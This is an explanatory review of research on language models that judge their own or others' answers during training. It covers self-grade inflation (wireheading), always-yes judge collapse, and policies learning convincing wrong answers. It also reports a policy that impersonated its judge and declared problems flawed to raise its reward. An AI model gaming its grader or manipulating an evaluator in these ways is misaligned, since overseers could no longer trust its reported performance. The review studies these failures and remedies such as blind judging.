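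*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studied the case in which the training program does reward a model's verdict. The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s, in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. In AI, it means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

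In their decision problem, the model sees a prompt and chooses a pair: an answer $y$ and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1. The designer wants good answers, but the reward the model receives is $g$. Africa and Ting analyse this within a standard model of an agent that acts in steps, sees only part of the state of the world, and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. They assume that a manipulating action $a_w$, such as writing the top grade, is always available and always earns the maximum reward of 1. Any action $a$ that sticks to the task earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. Their lemma is that manipulation is then always better:

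$$Q^*(s, a_w) - Q^*(s, a) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that always manipulates receives 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the maximum possible. An agent that does the task once and then acts optimally receives at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. If an honest grade never exceeds 0.7, for instance, each honest step reduces the total from that state by at least 0.3.

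*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a similar result in a grid world containing rocks and diamonds. An optimal agent that can change its own reward function sets the reward for both objects to 1 and then collects both.

Africa and Ting's lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions. It identifies the best policy for an agent whose reward is its own grade, but does not show that a language model will learn that policy in a few hundred updates. It also does not predict bad answers. An excellent summary and nonsense receive the same reward if both get the top grade, so the reward stops depending on the answer.

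To find out what models actually learn, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside label |
| Honest | Yes | An outside label |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The experiments used three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. The training method was REINFORCE, a simpler method related to GRPO that compares each reward with a running average of earlier rewards. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. Under Honest and Selfgrade, the model first wrote an answer and then a grade, and the update covered both.

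Summarization under Selfgrade produced the largest inflation. The Llama model's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under Control. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarization, it reached about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 under Selfgrade. Under Honest, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed top grade has a greater advantage on ambiguous tasks, where an honest attempt has a lower expected reward. A model can also learn a task and inflate its grades in the same run, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where it reached an accuracy of 0.75.

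For summarization, "accuracy" is a ROUGE score, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score poorly, so an accuracy of 0.20 does not mean that one summary in five was right. Grade inflation on this task is therefore a quality grade minus a word-overlap score. If a model gave a decent summary 0.75 and its ROUGE score were 0.20, the model would appear to inflate its grade by 0.55. Africa and Ting attribute the inflation under Honest to the models' baseline overconfidence, but it may come partly from this mismatch between scales. The difference between Selfgrade and Honest is more informative because both use the same scales.

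The gradient formula also helps explain that difference. Under Honest, an answer earns the same reward whatever grade the model writes, so the updates to the grade cancel out on average, but under Selfgrade a higher grade earns more, so the updates push it up. Because the two conditions use the same prompts, the experiment is good evidence that training a model on the grades it writes, with those grades as the reward, inflates them. It covers only two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three tasks, and short runs.

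Africa and Ting's experiment is weaker evidence about self-judging with GRPO, where the program usually trains the model on the answer alone. They could have tested that case with a fourth condition in which the model's grade set the reward but the program trained the model only on the answer. If the grades still inflated as much, training on the grade could not be the main cause. Africa and Ting also did not have a separate model assign the grades, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing weights.

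In a blog post, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the researchers write that they do not consider the problem a huge concern at present, because developers usually curate self-evaluation data before training on it. They expect it to matter more if models train continuously without supervision. A reader asked whether accuracy might recover in a longer run. One of the researchers replied that the pressure on the grade would probably vanish once every grade reached the maximum, leaving only whatever pressure came from the answer. With a running-average baseline, even that should fade, because if every answer earns 1, the average approaches 1 and the advantages approach zero.

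### The collapse in Soft-SVeRL

Dash and colleagues report a collapse in a larger and more realistic setting. They started from a version of Command R7B, Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model, that had been further fine-tuned on maths and code. The 56,339 training prompts contain 25 types of constraint, including length limits, required keywords and formatting rules. A program can check every constraint, but the researchers did not use it to set the rewards in their self-judging runs. They measured progress on IFEval, a program-scored benchmark of 541 prompts with the same types of constraint.

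Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each training prompt into a checklist, usually of five to eight yes-or-no questions. The judge read the instruction and the response and answered one question at a time, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers.

This reward works well with a capable separate judge. Over 500 steps, the policy's IFEval score rose from 73.89% to 84.20% with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and to 85.00% with GPT-OSS-120B. Training directly on the rule-checking program brought it to 88.92%. The checklist format alone therefore can't explain a later failure with a self-judge.

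When the policy judged itself without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to always-yes collapse and give two causes.

The first proposed cause, called correlated priors, is that the judge starts with the same biases as the policy. The judge may be most overconfident about the responses that the policy produces most easily. It may therefore do well on a general test set and still be unreliable on the policy's own responses, which it has to grade during training. The other proposed cause, gradient coupling, is that a shared update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient.

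Another run helps to separate these causes. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy, with the same kind of checklist, so it had all of the starting policy's biases but could not change during training. The policy's IFEval score was 73.83% at step 200, almost exactly where it began. Correlated priors could explain why the policy learned nothing useful from this judge, but they did not cause a collapse within 200 steps. The contrast with the live judge is the best evidence in the paper that updating the judge's weights during training matters.

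However, the comparison is uneven because the figure for the frozen judge comes from step 200 and the figure for the live judge from step 400. Accuracy under a frozen judge can also peak and then decline, as Rentschler and Roberts saw with two small judges, so it might have declined here too in a longer run. A fair test would compare the two judges at the same step, over several runs with different random seeds.

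Even if the live judge caused the collapse, the paper does not establish how, because Dash and colleagues do not state whether the unprotected run trained on the verdicts as well as the responses. Their full method trains the responses with one objective and the judge with separate ones, which are part of the safeguards. If the unprotected run only dropped the safeguards, it trained only on responses, and the judge could have become more lenient only as a side effect. But a figure caption describes the two roles as "optimized jointly using the verifier's own reward signal", which could mean that the model was also rewarded for approving verdicts. In that case the run included the judge term, like Africa and Ting's Selfgrade condition, and gradient coupling would be a good description of what happened.

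The paper's mathematical appendix does not resolve this. It derives a gradient for the judge's weights, but the objective is different: to make known good responses more likely under an idealized policy. Following that gradient lowers the judge's scores for the policy's typical responses. Dash and colleagues use the result to motivate one of their safeguards. The derivation also assumes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and their training runs had no such penalty.

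The evidence for the always-yes judge is also indirect. Dash and colleagues report that the measured reward rose in the unprotected run, but give no figures for the reward or the judge's approval rate. They infer the collapse from the drop in IFEval scores, which they call "consistent with always-yes collapse". A policy that learned to exploit fixed weaknesses in its judge would also score lower on IFEval.

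A judge that approved every response could not have caused the whole fall, because a group of equal rewards provides no learning signal in GRPO. For the policy's score to drop by 19 points, the judge must still have scored some responses differently, and training on those differences must have made the policy worse.

A judge that approves almost everything could cause the drop in IFEval, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose seven responses out of eight pass every item and the eighth fails one item out of six. The standard formula gives the seven an advantage of about +0.38 and the eighth about −2.65. These values would be the same if the eighth response had failed every item, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. A nearly uniform judge can therefore still cause full-sized updates, and if its few rejections are mostly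 mistakes, those updates are mostly noise. This would connect always-yes collapse to the drop in IFEval, but it is a hypothesis about the run that Dash and colleagues did not measure.

To tell whether the judge has become more lenient or the policy has changed, the researchers could save responses from the starting policy and have the judge grade them again at later stages of training. The rule-checking program already identifies which constraints each response breaks. If the later judge approved more violations in these responses, it would have become more lenient. If its verdicts stayed the same, the rise in approval would have to come from new kinds of response.

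### What training on answers does to the judge

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much training a model to solve problems changes its ability to judge solutions. They trained three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps to solve maths problems, with rewards from an answer key and no training on verdicts. They then tested how accurately these models judged solutions written by a separate DeepSeek model. For comparison, they trained other copies only to judge their own solutions, rewarding verdicts that matched the answer key.

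| Judging accuracy | Before training | After training on answers | After training on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

Training on answers left judging almost unchanged in the smallest model, made it worse in the middle one and improved it in the largest. This fits the side-effect formula, which allows a change in either direction. Training on verdicts improved judging in all three models, and in the smallest it had a far larger effect than training on answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model the two effects were similar, so side effects are not always small.

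These results do not rule out that a model becomes a more lenient judge when it is trained on its own verdicts. The rewards here came from an answer key, and a policy rewarded by its own verdicts may learn different habits. Judging accuracy also combines both kinds of error, so a judge that approved more wrong solutions and rejected fewer right ones could become much more lenient while its accuracy stayed the same.

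Chen and Pan's experiment on image generators is closer to self-judging. They used Scale-RAE, a model that can produce images and answer questions about them. The reward was the score the model gave "Yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. The judge used the weights being trained in one condition and the original weights in the other, and the same parts of the policy were trained in both. Chen and Pan blocked any gradient through the reward in both conditions, so the judge term was absent and a live judge could change only as a side effect of training the policy.

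To measure the change, they assembled pairs of good and bad images for the same prompts before training and had the judge score these pairs throughout. At the start, the judge ranked the good image above the bad one 81.2% of the time. Side effects alone lowered the live judge's figure to 63.0% (chance is 50%), while the frozen judge's stayed at 81.2%.

The damaged judge also led to worse results. Chen and Pan ran each condition with five random seeds and measured how far the judge's reward diverged from the ratings of three independent image-scoring models. The gap was larger in every live-judge run than in any frozen-judge run. On GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, the policy lost 9.4 points with the live judge and 7.6 with the frozen one.

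This is the strongest evidence that shared weights contribute to reward inflation, but it also suggests that their role is limited. The policy with the frozen judge lost about four fifths as much on GenEval as the policy with the live judge, so most of the harm in this experiment occurred without a changing judge. The test with saved images shows that the judge became worse at distinguishing between images, not that it became more lenient, because raising every score equally would not change how it ranked the pairs. The effect may also depend on the kind of reward. When Chen and Pan rewarded the model for how well it could reconstruct its own images from noise, live and frozen judges led to nearly the same GenEval scores.

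The evidence of harmful side effects is weaker for language models. Rentschler and Roberts got similar results with live and frozen judges in their shorter GSM8K runs, and they did no long run with a frozen judge.

Experiments with separate judges show that a judge can come to approve nearly every answer without sharing weights with the policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K with judges whose weights never changed. In one pairing, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge graded a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Over 150 steps, the judge's approval rate for the policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 68% to 100%, while the policy's accuracy on those problems fell from 33% to 9%. From the approval rate and accuracy alone, this run would look like always-yes collapse, but the fixed judge was exactly as strict at the end as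 at the beginning.

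## The view that judging a finished answer causes the inflation

Wang's frozen judges shared no weights with the policies whose answers they overrated, so shared weights cannot explain those runs. Zhou proposes that a judge reading a finished answer without a reference answer scores how plausible the answer looks, not whether it is correct. Training then makes plausible wrong answers more common, and the reward rises with them. If Zhou is right, the inflation can occur whether the judge is live, frozen or a separate model.

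### Wrong answers that look right

Wang gives an example of such an answer. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 instead of 41. A frozen 7-billion-parameter judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1 and approved it. Only the last sum is wrong, so a reader who follows the method without redoing the addition would approve it too.

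Judges respond to plausibility even when nobody has trained a policy against them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that can judge images as well as text. The judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation than when they came alone. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain ones. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" on their own, it accepted 36–39% once they had a plausible explanation, but only 10% when the added text didn't support the answer, so the content of the explanation mattered, not just the extra text. After a 13-point shift, a judge's verdicts still depend partly on correctness, but a policy in training can search for whatever its judge scores highest.

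### Zhou's experiment

Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K in two rounds. In each round the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, and the same model graded every answer from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Without using reference answers, Zhou paired an approved answer with a rejected answer to the same question and used these pairs for DPO.

The policy, with its reasoning mode switched off, had to return a short structured record containing a final answer and a "trace" of its working. The judge saw the question, the final answer and the trace. It was prompted to be strict, to ignore any instructions inside the answer, and to solve the problem independently, but the procedure did not check whether it did.

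In the audit against the hidden answer key, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose by an average of 22 points across three random seeds, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was already 51 points before training, because the untrained judge approved most wrong answers, and training widened it by another 23 points.

As a control, Zhou ran the same loop but rewarded exact matches to the answer key. The inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about 3 points. DPO therefore inflates the pass rate on this task only when the preference pairs come from the judge's verdicts.

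Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The pass rate inflated in three of five seeds, rising by 16, 21 and 16 points while accuracy stayed around 24%. The false-positive rate in those three runs rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. Their answers also grew longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the other two seeds, the pass rate fell slightly. Whether a run inflates under this procedure seems to depend partly on chance, so a single run without inflation is poor evidence that a method prevents it.

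### Whether the judge or the answers changed

A judge that had become more lenient could also explain the pass rates. To separate the two explanations, Zhou had a frozen copy of the starting model grade wrong answers from before and after training. Judges from two other model families also graded the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers.

| Frozen judge | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
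|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the starting model) | 65% | 89% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |

None of these judges changed, so the answers must have become more convincing. A larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge still approved 77% of the new wrong answers. Inflation doesn't require the judge to deteriorate, though a live judge may also do so, as Chen and Pan's did.

The table gives weaker support to Zhou's further claim that all judges share the blind spot. The Gemma judge's false-positive rate rose about two thirds of the way from its starting point to 100%, much like the starting model's, but the Llama judge's rose only 17% of the way. Wang found a similar pattern by showing a smaller Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5 judges. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen2.5 judges moved the Llama judge's rate 7% to 36% of the way to 100%, and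 answers that had fooled the smallest one hardly moved it. Only part of what a policy learns works on judges in general, while the rest works only on the judge it trained with or that judge's relatives.

Zhou also trained the Qwen3 policy directly against a Llama judge and reports a final gap of about 40 points, as evidence that using a judge from another model family does not prevent inflation. However, a judge that approves 48% of wrong answers already has a gap of up to 38 points when the policy is right 21% of the time (0.79 × 0.48), so most of the 40 points may have been there before training began. The run shows that the Llama judge was unreliable, but it is weak evidence that training against it caused inflation.

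Other evidence suggests that similarity between judge and policy matters. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 models as solvers and judges, without training any of them against a judge. Filtering answers through a judge improved accuracy most when the judge came from a different family and least when the model judged itself. Models that were better at solving the problems approved more of their own and their relatives' wrong answers, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Part of the reason may be that strong reasoning models check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found signs of this in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs, so the remaining errors may be ones the model can't detect. Zhou's results show that inflation can occur without shared weights, but they don't rule out that sharing weights, the extreme case of similarity,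 contributes to it.

A policy's pass rate can rise on new questions, as it did in Zhou's audit, only if the policy also learns something general. Yue and Vance (2026) found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that policies often fail to do this. In their experiments, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer trivia questions in a few words or to say "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge approved the wrong answers of the model it had trained 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The models had memorised individual wrong answers that their judge approved, which didn't help them on new questions.

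The same study suggests how to reconcile the two results. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs, because the form of an answer does not depend on the question. GSM8K solutions include working, and a policy can learn to make working look convincing whatever the problem. A three-word trivia answer leaves little room for this. Zhou's account may therefore apply mainly to answers long enough to include supporting reasoning.

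### A panel that must agree

Zhou tested a panel that passes an answer only if a Qwen3, a Llama and a Gemma judge all approve it. After a model was trained against the self-judge alone, the panel still passed 55% of the model's wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. If the judges made different mistakes, the panel should have caught most of those answers. Rentschler and Roberts used a less strict panel, which averaged the scores of four judges, and accuracy also collapsed.

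In the 55% run, the Llama judge alone passed 57%, so the other two members rejected almost nothing that it had passed. The panel approved 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected from three judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors. Most of the panel's failure came from the leniency of its members, and the overlap between their errors accounts for the remaining 84 or so.

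Overlap between judges' errors matters more when the judges are stricter. The three judges in another of Zhou's panels approved 45%, 60% and 26% of a set of wrong programs written without any training against a judge. If their errors had been unrelated, about 7% of the programs would have passed all three, but 16% did. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the same effect on a text-classification task. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, when fewer than one item would be expected if their errors were independent, and the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Judges can also wrongly reject the same answers. When one of Yue and Vance's four judges, each from a different laboratory, rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too.

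Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. At the start, the panel approved right answers 36 percentage points more often than wrong ones; by the end, the difference was 6 points. The false-positive rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that had no part in the reward also rose, from 56% to 85%. This is better evidence of a shared blind spot than the modest rise in the Llama judge's approvals, because here the policy was rewarded only for answers that judges from every model family approved.

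Zhou gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose each answer has a degree of plausibility $s$, and judge $i$ approves it with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ increases. If the judges decide independently once $s$ is fixed, they all approve with probability

$$q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\cdots q_N(s)$$

If every factor approaches 1 for very plausible answers, so does the product. Three judges that each approve such an answer 95% of the time will all approve it 86% of the time. A majority vote, or any other rule that accepts unanimously approved answers and never counts an extra approval against an answer, is at least as easy to satisfy as unanimity.

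The argument assumes that all the judges score answers by the same standard of plausibility, and that a policy can learn to write wrong answers that score at the top of it. The panel experiment makes this believable for three judges on grade-school maths. The assumption would fail for a judge that redid the arithmetic, because it would mark down a wrong total however well the solution read.

### Policies that can show their working

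The main weakness of the GSM8K result is that the policy had little chance to improve. Under the restricted format it got about 20% of the questions right, but the same model solved 93% when Zhou let it work through them. With reasoning suppressed, the policy had few ways to fix its many wrong answers, so making them more convincing was almost the only way to raise the reward. Even training with the answer key raised accuracy by only 3 points. The experiment shows what training on verdicts does when improvement is nearly blocked, but not whether a policy would improve its answers or make wrong ones more convincing if it could do either.

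Zhou has some evidence from a policy with its reasoning mode on, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems. Hidden unit tests determined which programs worked. Instead of training the model, Zhou used best-of-N selection, in which the judge grades several candidates and the procedure keeps one that the judge approves. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's approval and the unit test results grew from 20 to 59 points. Some of that growth is automatic, since more candidates give the judge more chances to find one it approves. The share of selected programs that worked is more telling, and it rose only from 27% to 29%.

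The sign of the gap also depended on the prompt. On the same programs, a Llama judge was too harsh by 11 points under a strict instruction and too generous by 72 under a lenient one. Zhou takes this as evidence that the verdicts depend on the prompt's framing rather than on whether the programs are correct. At a minimum, a trainer who measures the gap with one prompt learns little about how the same judge would behave with another prompt.

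Wang's policies wrote ordinary worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which makes them a closer test of training. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, approval of the smaller policy's answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting level. The judges limited the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's improvement, since the same recipe with rewards based on the true answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no detectable gain even with those rewards, so the judges may not be why it failed to improve, and Zhou's result has the same ambiguity. Within each family the larger judge was fooled less, which suggests that better judges reduce the problem. However, all of Wang's judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning,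 which left them little opportunity to redo the arithmetic.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, removed both restrictions. Their policy, a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned freely on hard competition-style maths problems. The judge was a frozen, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which also wrote out its reasoning. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems began slightly below the judge's 67%, peaked at about 73%, and then declined while the reward kept rising. A policy trained on true answers reached 77%.

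The early gain counts against the strongest form of Zhou's claim. A judge that measured only plausibility could hardly have helped the policy solve more problems, so its verdicts must have partly tracked correctness at first. The later decline supports the rest of the account, because it happened even though the judge never changed and shared no weights with the policy. Letting both models reason delayed the inflation but did not prevent it. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fifty words, the policy learned to exploit it sooner.

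The policy in that study learned to do more than make plausible mistakes. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted commentary written as if by the judge or another reviewer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Plausible mistakes and these other tactics all reach the judge through text the policy controls, and that text can change how the judge evaluates an answer as well as what it concludes.

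### Two limits on the gap

Zhou derives a limit on the gap for any judge and a tighter one for a judge that solves the problem itself. As before, $a$ is the policy's accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. Subtracting $a$ from the pass rate gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - a(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge approves, and the second subtracts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge approves everything, where it equals the share of wrong answers. No experiment could break this bound, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The bound shows where inflation can grow but doesn't test why it occurs.

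Zhou's runs with four sizes of Qwen3 came close to the limit. The results are averages over three seeds on a sample of 128 questions that was slightly easier than the full test set.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pass rate after | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 points | 84.1 points |
| 4 billion | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 points | 70.1 points |
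| 8 billion | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 points | 66.9 points |
| 14 billion | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 points | 60.9 points |

The largest model had the smallest gap mainly because it wrote fewer wrong answers. As a share of the maximum, its gap was larger than the smallest model's (87% compared with 76%). Using a larger model as its own judge did not visibly reduce the inflation here, perhaps because the policy grew along with the judge, whereas Wang could enlarge the judge without changing the policy.

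The second limit applies to a judge that works out its own answer $S$ and approves the policy's answer $A$ only if the two match. Suppose each question has one right answer. If the judge approves a wrong answer, its own answer must be the same wrong answer. Therefore

$$f = P(S = A \mid A \text{ wrong}) \;\le\; P(S \text{ wrong} \mid A \text{ wrong})$$

If the judge is no more likely to fail on the questions that the policy got wrong, the right-hand side is simply the judge's overall error rate, and

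$$f \le 1 - \text{the judge's solving accuracy}$$

A judge that solves 93% of the problems can't have a false-positive rate above 7%. The rate will usually be lower, since two models that both fail on a problem may give different wrong answers.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a problem that the policy gets wrong is probably harder than average. In the worst case, all of the judge's mistakes fall on questions that the policy also got wrong, and the limit becomes the judge's error rate divided by the policy's. This makes little difference for a policy with 20% accuracy, where the limit is $0.07/0.80$, or about 9%, but for a policy with 90% accuracy the limit rises to $0.07/0.10$, or 70%. Whether or not the errors are independent, wrong answers that the judge accepts can't make up more than 7% of all answers, so the gap can't exceed 7 points.

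### Having the judge answer first

The idea of having a judge solve the problem itself predates this debate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that a judge told to solve a problem before grading often repeated the mistake in the answers it was shown. The paper proposed having the judge solve the problem separately first, then giving it that solution as a reference for grading.

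Zhou compared several judging setups on wrong answers from the trained 4-billion-parameter policy. In the first, Zhou instructed the judge to recompute the result and reject the answer when uncertain. The judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-question sample. In the second, called commit-first, the prompt still included the policy's answer, but the judge had to write "My answer: ..." before comparing the two, and approval required a match. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, and the judge's own answers were right 97% of the time. Commit-first also lowered the false-positive rate of a Llama judge, to 3.5%. In the third, the prompt omitted the policy's answer. Over the full test set, this blind judge approved about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

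Zhou concludes that the judge was anchored, meaning that seeing the answer biased its verdict, because an independent solver with 93% accuracy could not have approved 71.9% of the wrong answers. Commit-first judging, which is supposed to remove only the anchor, makes two changes. The judge writes its own answer first, and approval then depends on whether the answer being graded matches it, rather than on the judge's overall opinion. Zhou reports no condition in which the judge commits to an answer and then gives a free verdict, which would show how much each change contributes.

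The amount of reasoning may matter too. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) in both the Gemma replication and the Qwen3 experiments. In the Gemma replication, the solving judge had its reasoning mode on and could use 2,048. Some of the improvement credited to removing the anchor could therefore come from the extra reasoning. There is very strong evidence that the whole procedure works on GSM8K, but it is much less clear which part of it is responsible.

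Zhou then used the blind judge's verdicts as the training reward. Across three seeds and two rounds, the blind judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers, while the ordinary judge's false-positive rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. In the Gemma replication, Qwen3-4B was the blind judge, and its false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5% in all three seeds.

This result makes sense because a judge that never sees the policy's answer is in effect writing an answer key, which the policy can't alter. Training on its verdicts is like training on a key with about 7% of the entries wrong. Yue and Vance made a similar key by taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model to each question, where enough of them agreed. On new questions, models trained on this key scored within 0.2 points of models trained on the real one, on a 100-point scale.

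The version in which the judge still sees the policy's answer lacks this guarantee, because the policy controls that text. Zhou tested it only for detecting errors, not as a reward. A policy like the one Kenton and colleagues trained, which learned to impersonate its judge, might also learn to influence what the judge commits to.

Accuracy also stayed essentially flat when the blind judge's verdicts were the reward. This does not show that such a reward is useless, because the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, had learned little even from true answers. Zhou therefore showed that the inflation ended, but did not show that self-judging then produces a better model.

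### When the judge makes the same mistake

On GSM8K, the blind judge solved problems far more accurately than the policy, although both used the same weights, because only the judge could reason at length. A trainer would rarely restrict the policy this way. If both can reason at length, their accuracies will be close, and both will tend to fail on the hardest questions.

In the programming experiment, with 16 candidates per problem, answering first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge did about as well. The gap grew from 59 to 64 points for the weaker 1.7-billion-parameter judge, most of whose own solutions were wrong.

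In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the remedy with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 candidate programs per run, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them using a standard evaluation toolkit. The search kept the candidates with the best combined score from the judge and a set of visible tests. Gozel counted a candidate as a false success if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests.

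| Task | False successes, ordinary judge (two runs of 96) | False successes, judge answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing lengths of time | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the second task the judge's own solution was wrong, and in one run the programs ended up with exactly the same score on the hidden tests as that solution. The remedy had stopped rewarding programs for getting the judge's approval, but now rewarded them for sharing its mistake.

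The interval task also complicates the anchoring explanation. The faulty programs merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which do not touch. The ordinary judge described what the responsible line did and gave it as a reason for full marks. When Gozel asked the same judge to solve the task three times, it succeeded once. Its false approvals may therefore have come from a misunderstanding of the task that it would have had even without seeing a candidate. The perfect result for commit-first judging may also have been partly luck, because the judge solved the task only once, before the search began, and happened to get it right. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper judge, solved the task three times out of three, and under the ordinary procedure it wrongly approved only 4 of 96 candidates.

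Hiding the answer does even less in some fields. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models answer questions about medical images, then answer them again without seeing the first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one was compatible with the same error 79% of the time. If anchoring were the main obstacle, hiding the answer would have corrected many of these mistakes. The models seem to have misread the image the same way twice, a correlated failure that violates the independence assumption.

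A judge that compares the policy's answer with its own can also reject a correct answer because its own is wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) gave judges their own answers as references and found that they became more reliable on questions they had answered correctly and less reliable on the rest. In training, rejecting correct answers would push the policy away from solving problems that its judge can't solve. A blind judge can therefore keep the reward accurate on problems it can already solve, but it offers little help on those it can't, which are the ones a trainer would most like the policy to learn.

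The remedy also requires a way to tell whether two answers match. For GSM8K, a program compares two whole numbers. But programs that do the same job can look quite different, and good essays on the same question may share neither a thesis nor a structure. A judge that wrote its own essay first and accepted only essays that matched it would reject most good ones. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a list of criteria or a set of runnable tests instead, but leaves this to future work.

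## Why wrongly approved answers multiply during training

A judge may approve a wrong answer because the judge shares the policy's biases, or because the answer is plausible enough to fool several judges. Either way, the approval trains the policy to produce that answer more often, so the next batch contains more answers of the same kind, which the judge also approves. The share of wrong answers that pass can therefore grow even if the judge never changes.

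### One group of eight answers

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem. Two are right, and the judge approves both. Six are wrong, and the judge approves three of them. With five approvals out of eight, the average reward is 0.625, so an approved answer has an advantage of +0.375 and a rejected one −0.625. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would scale these to about +0.77 and −1.29.)

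| Answers | Number | Advantage from the judge | Advantage from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 2 | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| Wrong but approved | 3 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| Wrong and rejected | 3 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

Three of the five answers that this update reinforces are wrong. The update still does some good, because every answer it discourages is wrong and the average advantage of a wrong answer is −0.125. But the mistaken approvals raise the group's average reward, which halves the right answers' advantage and so weakens their reinforcement.

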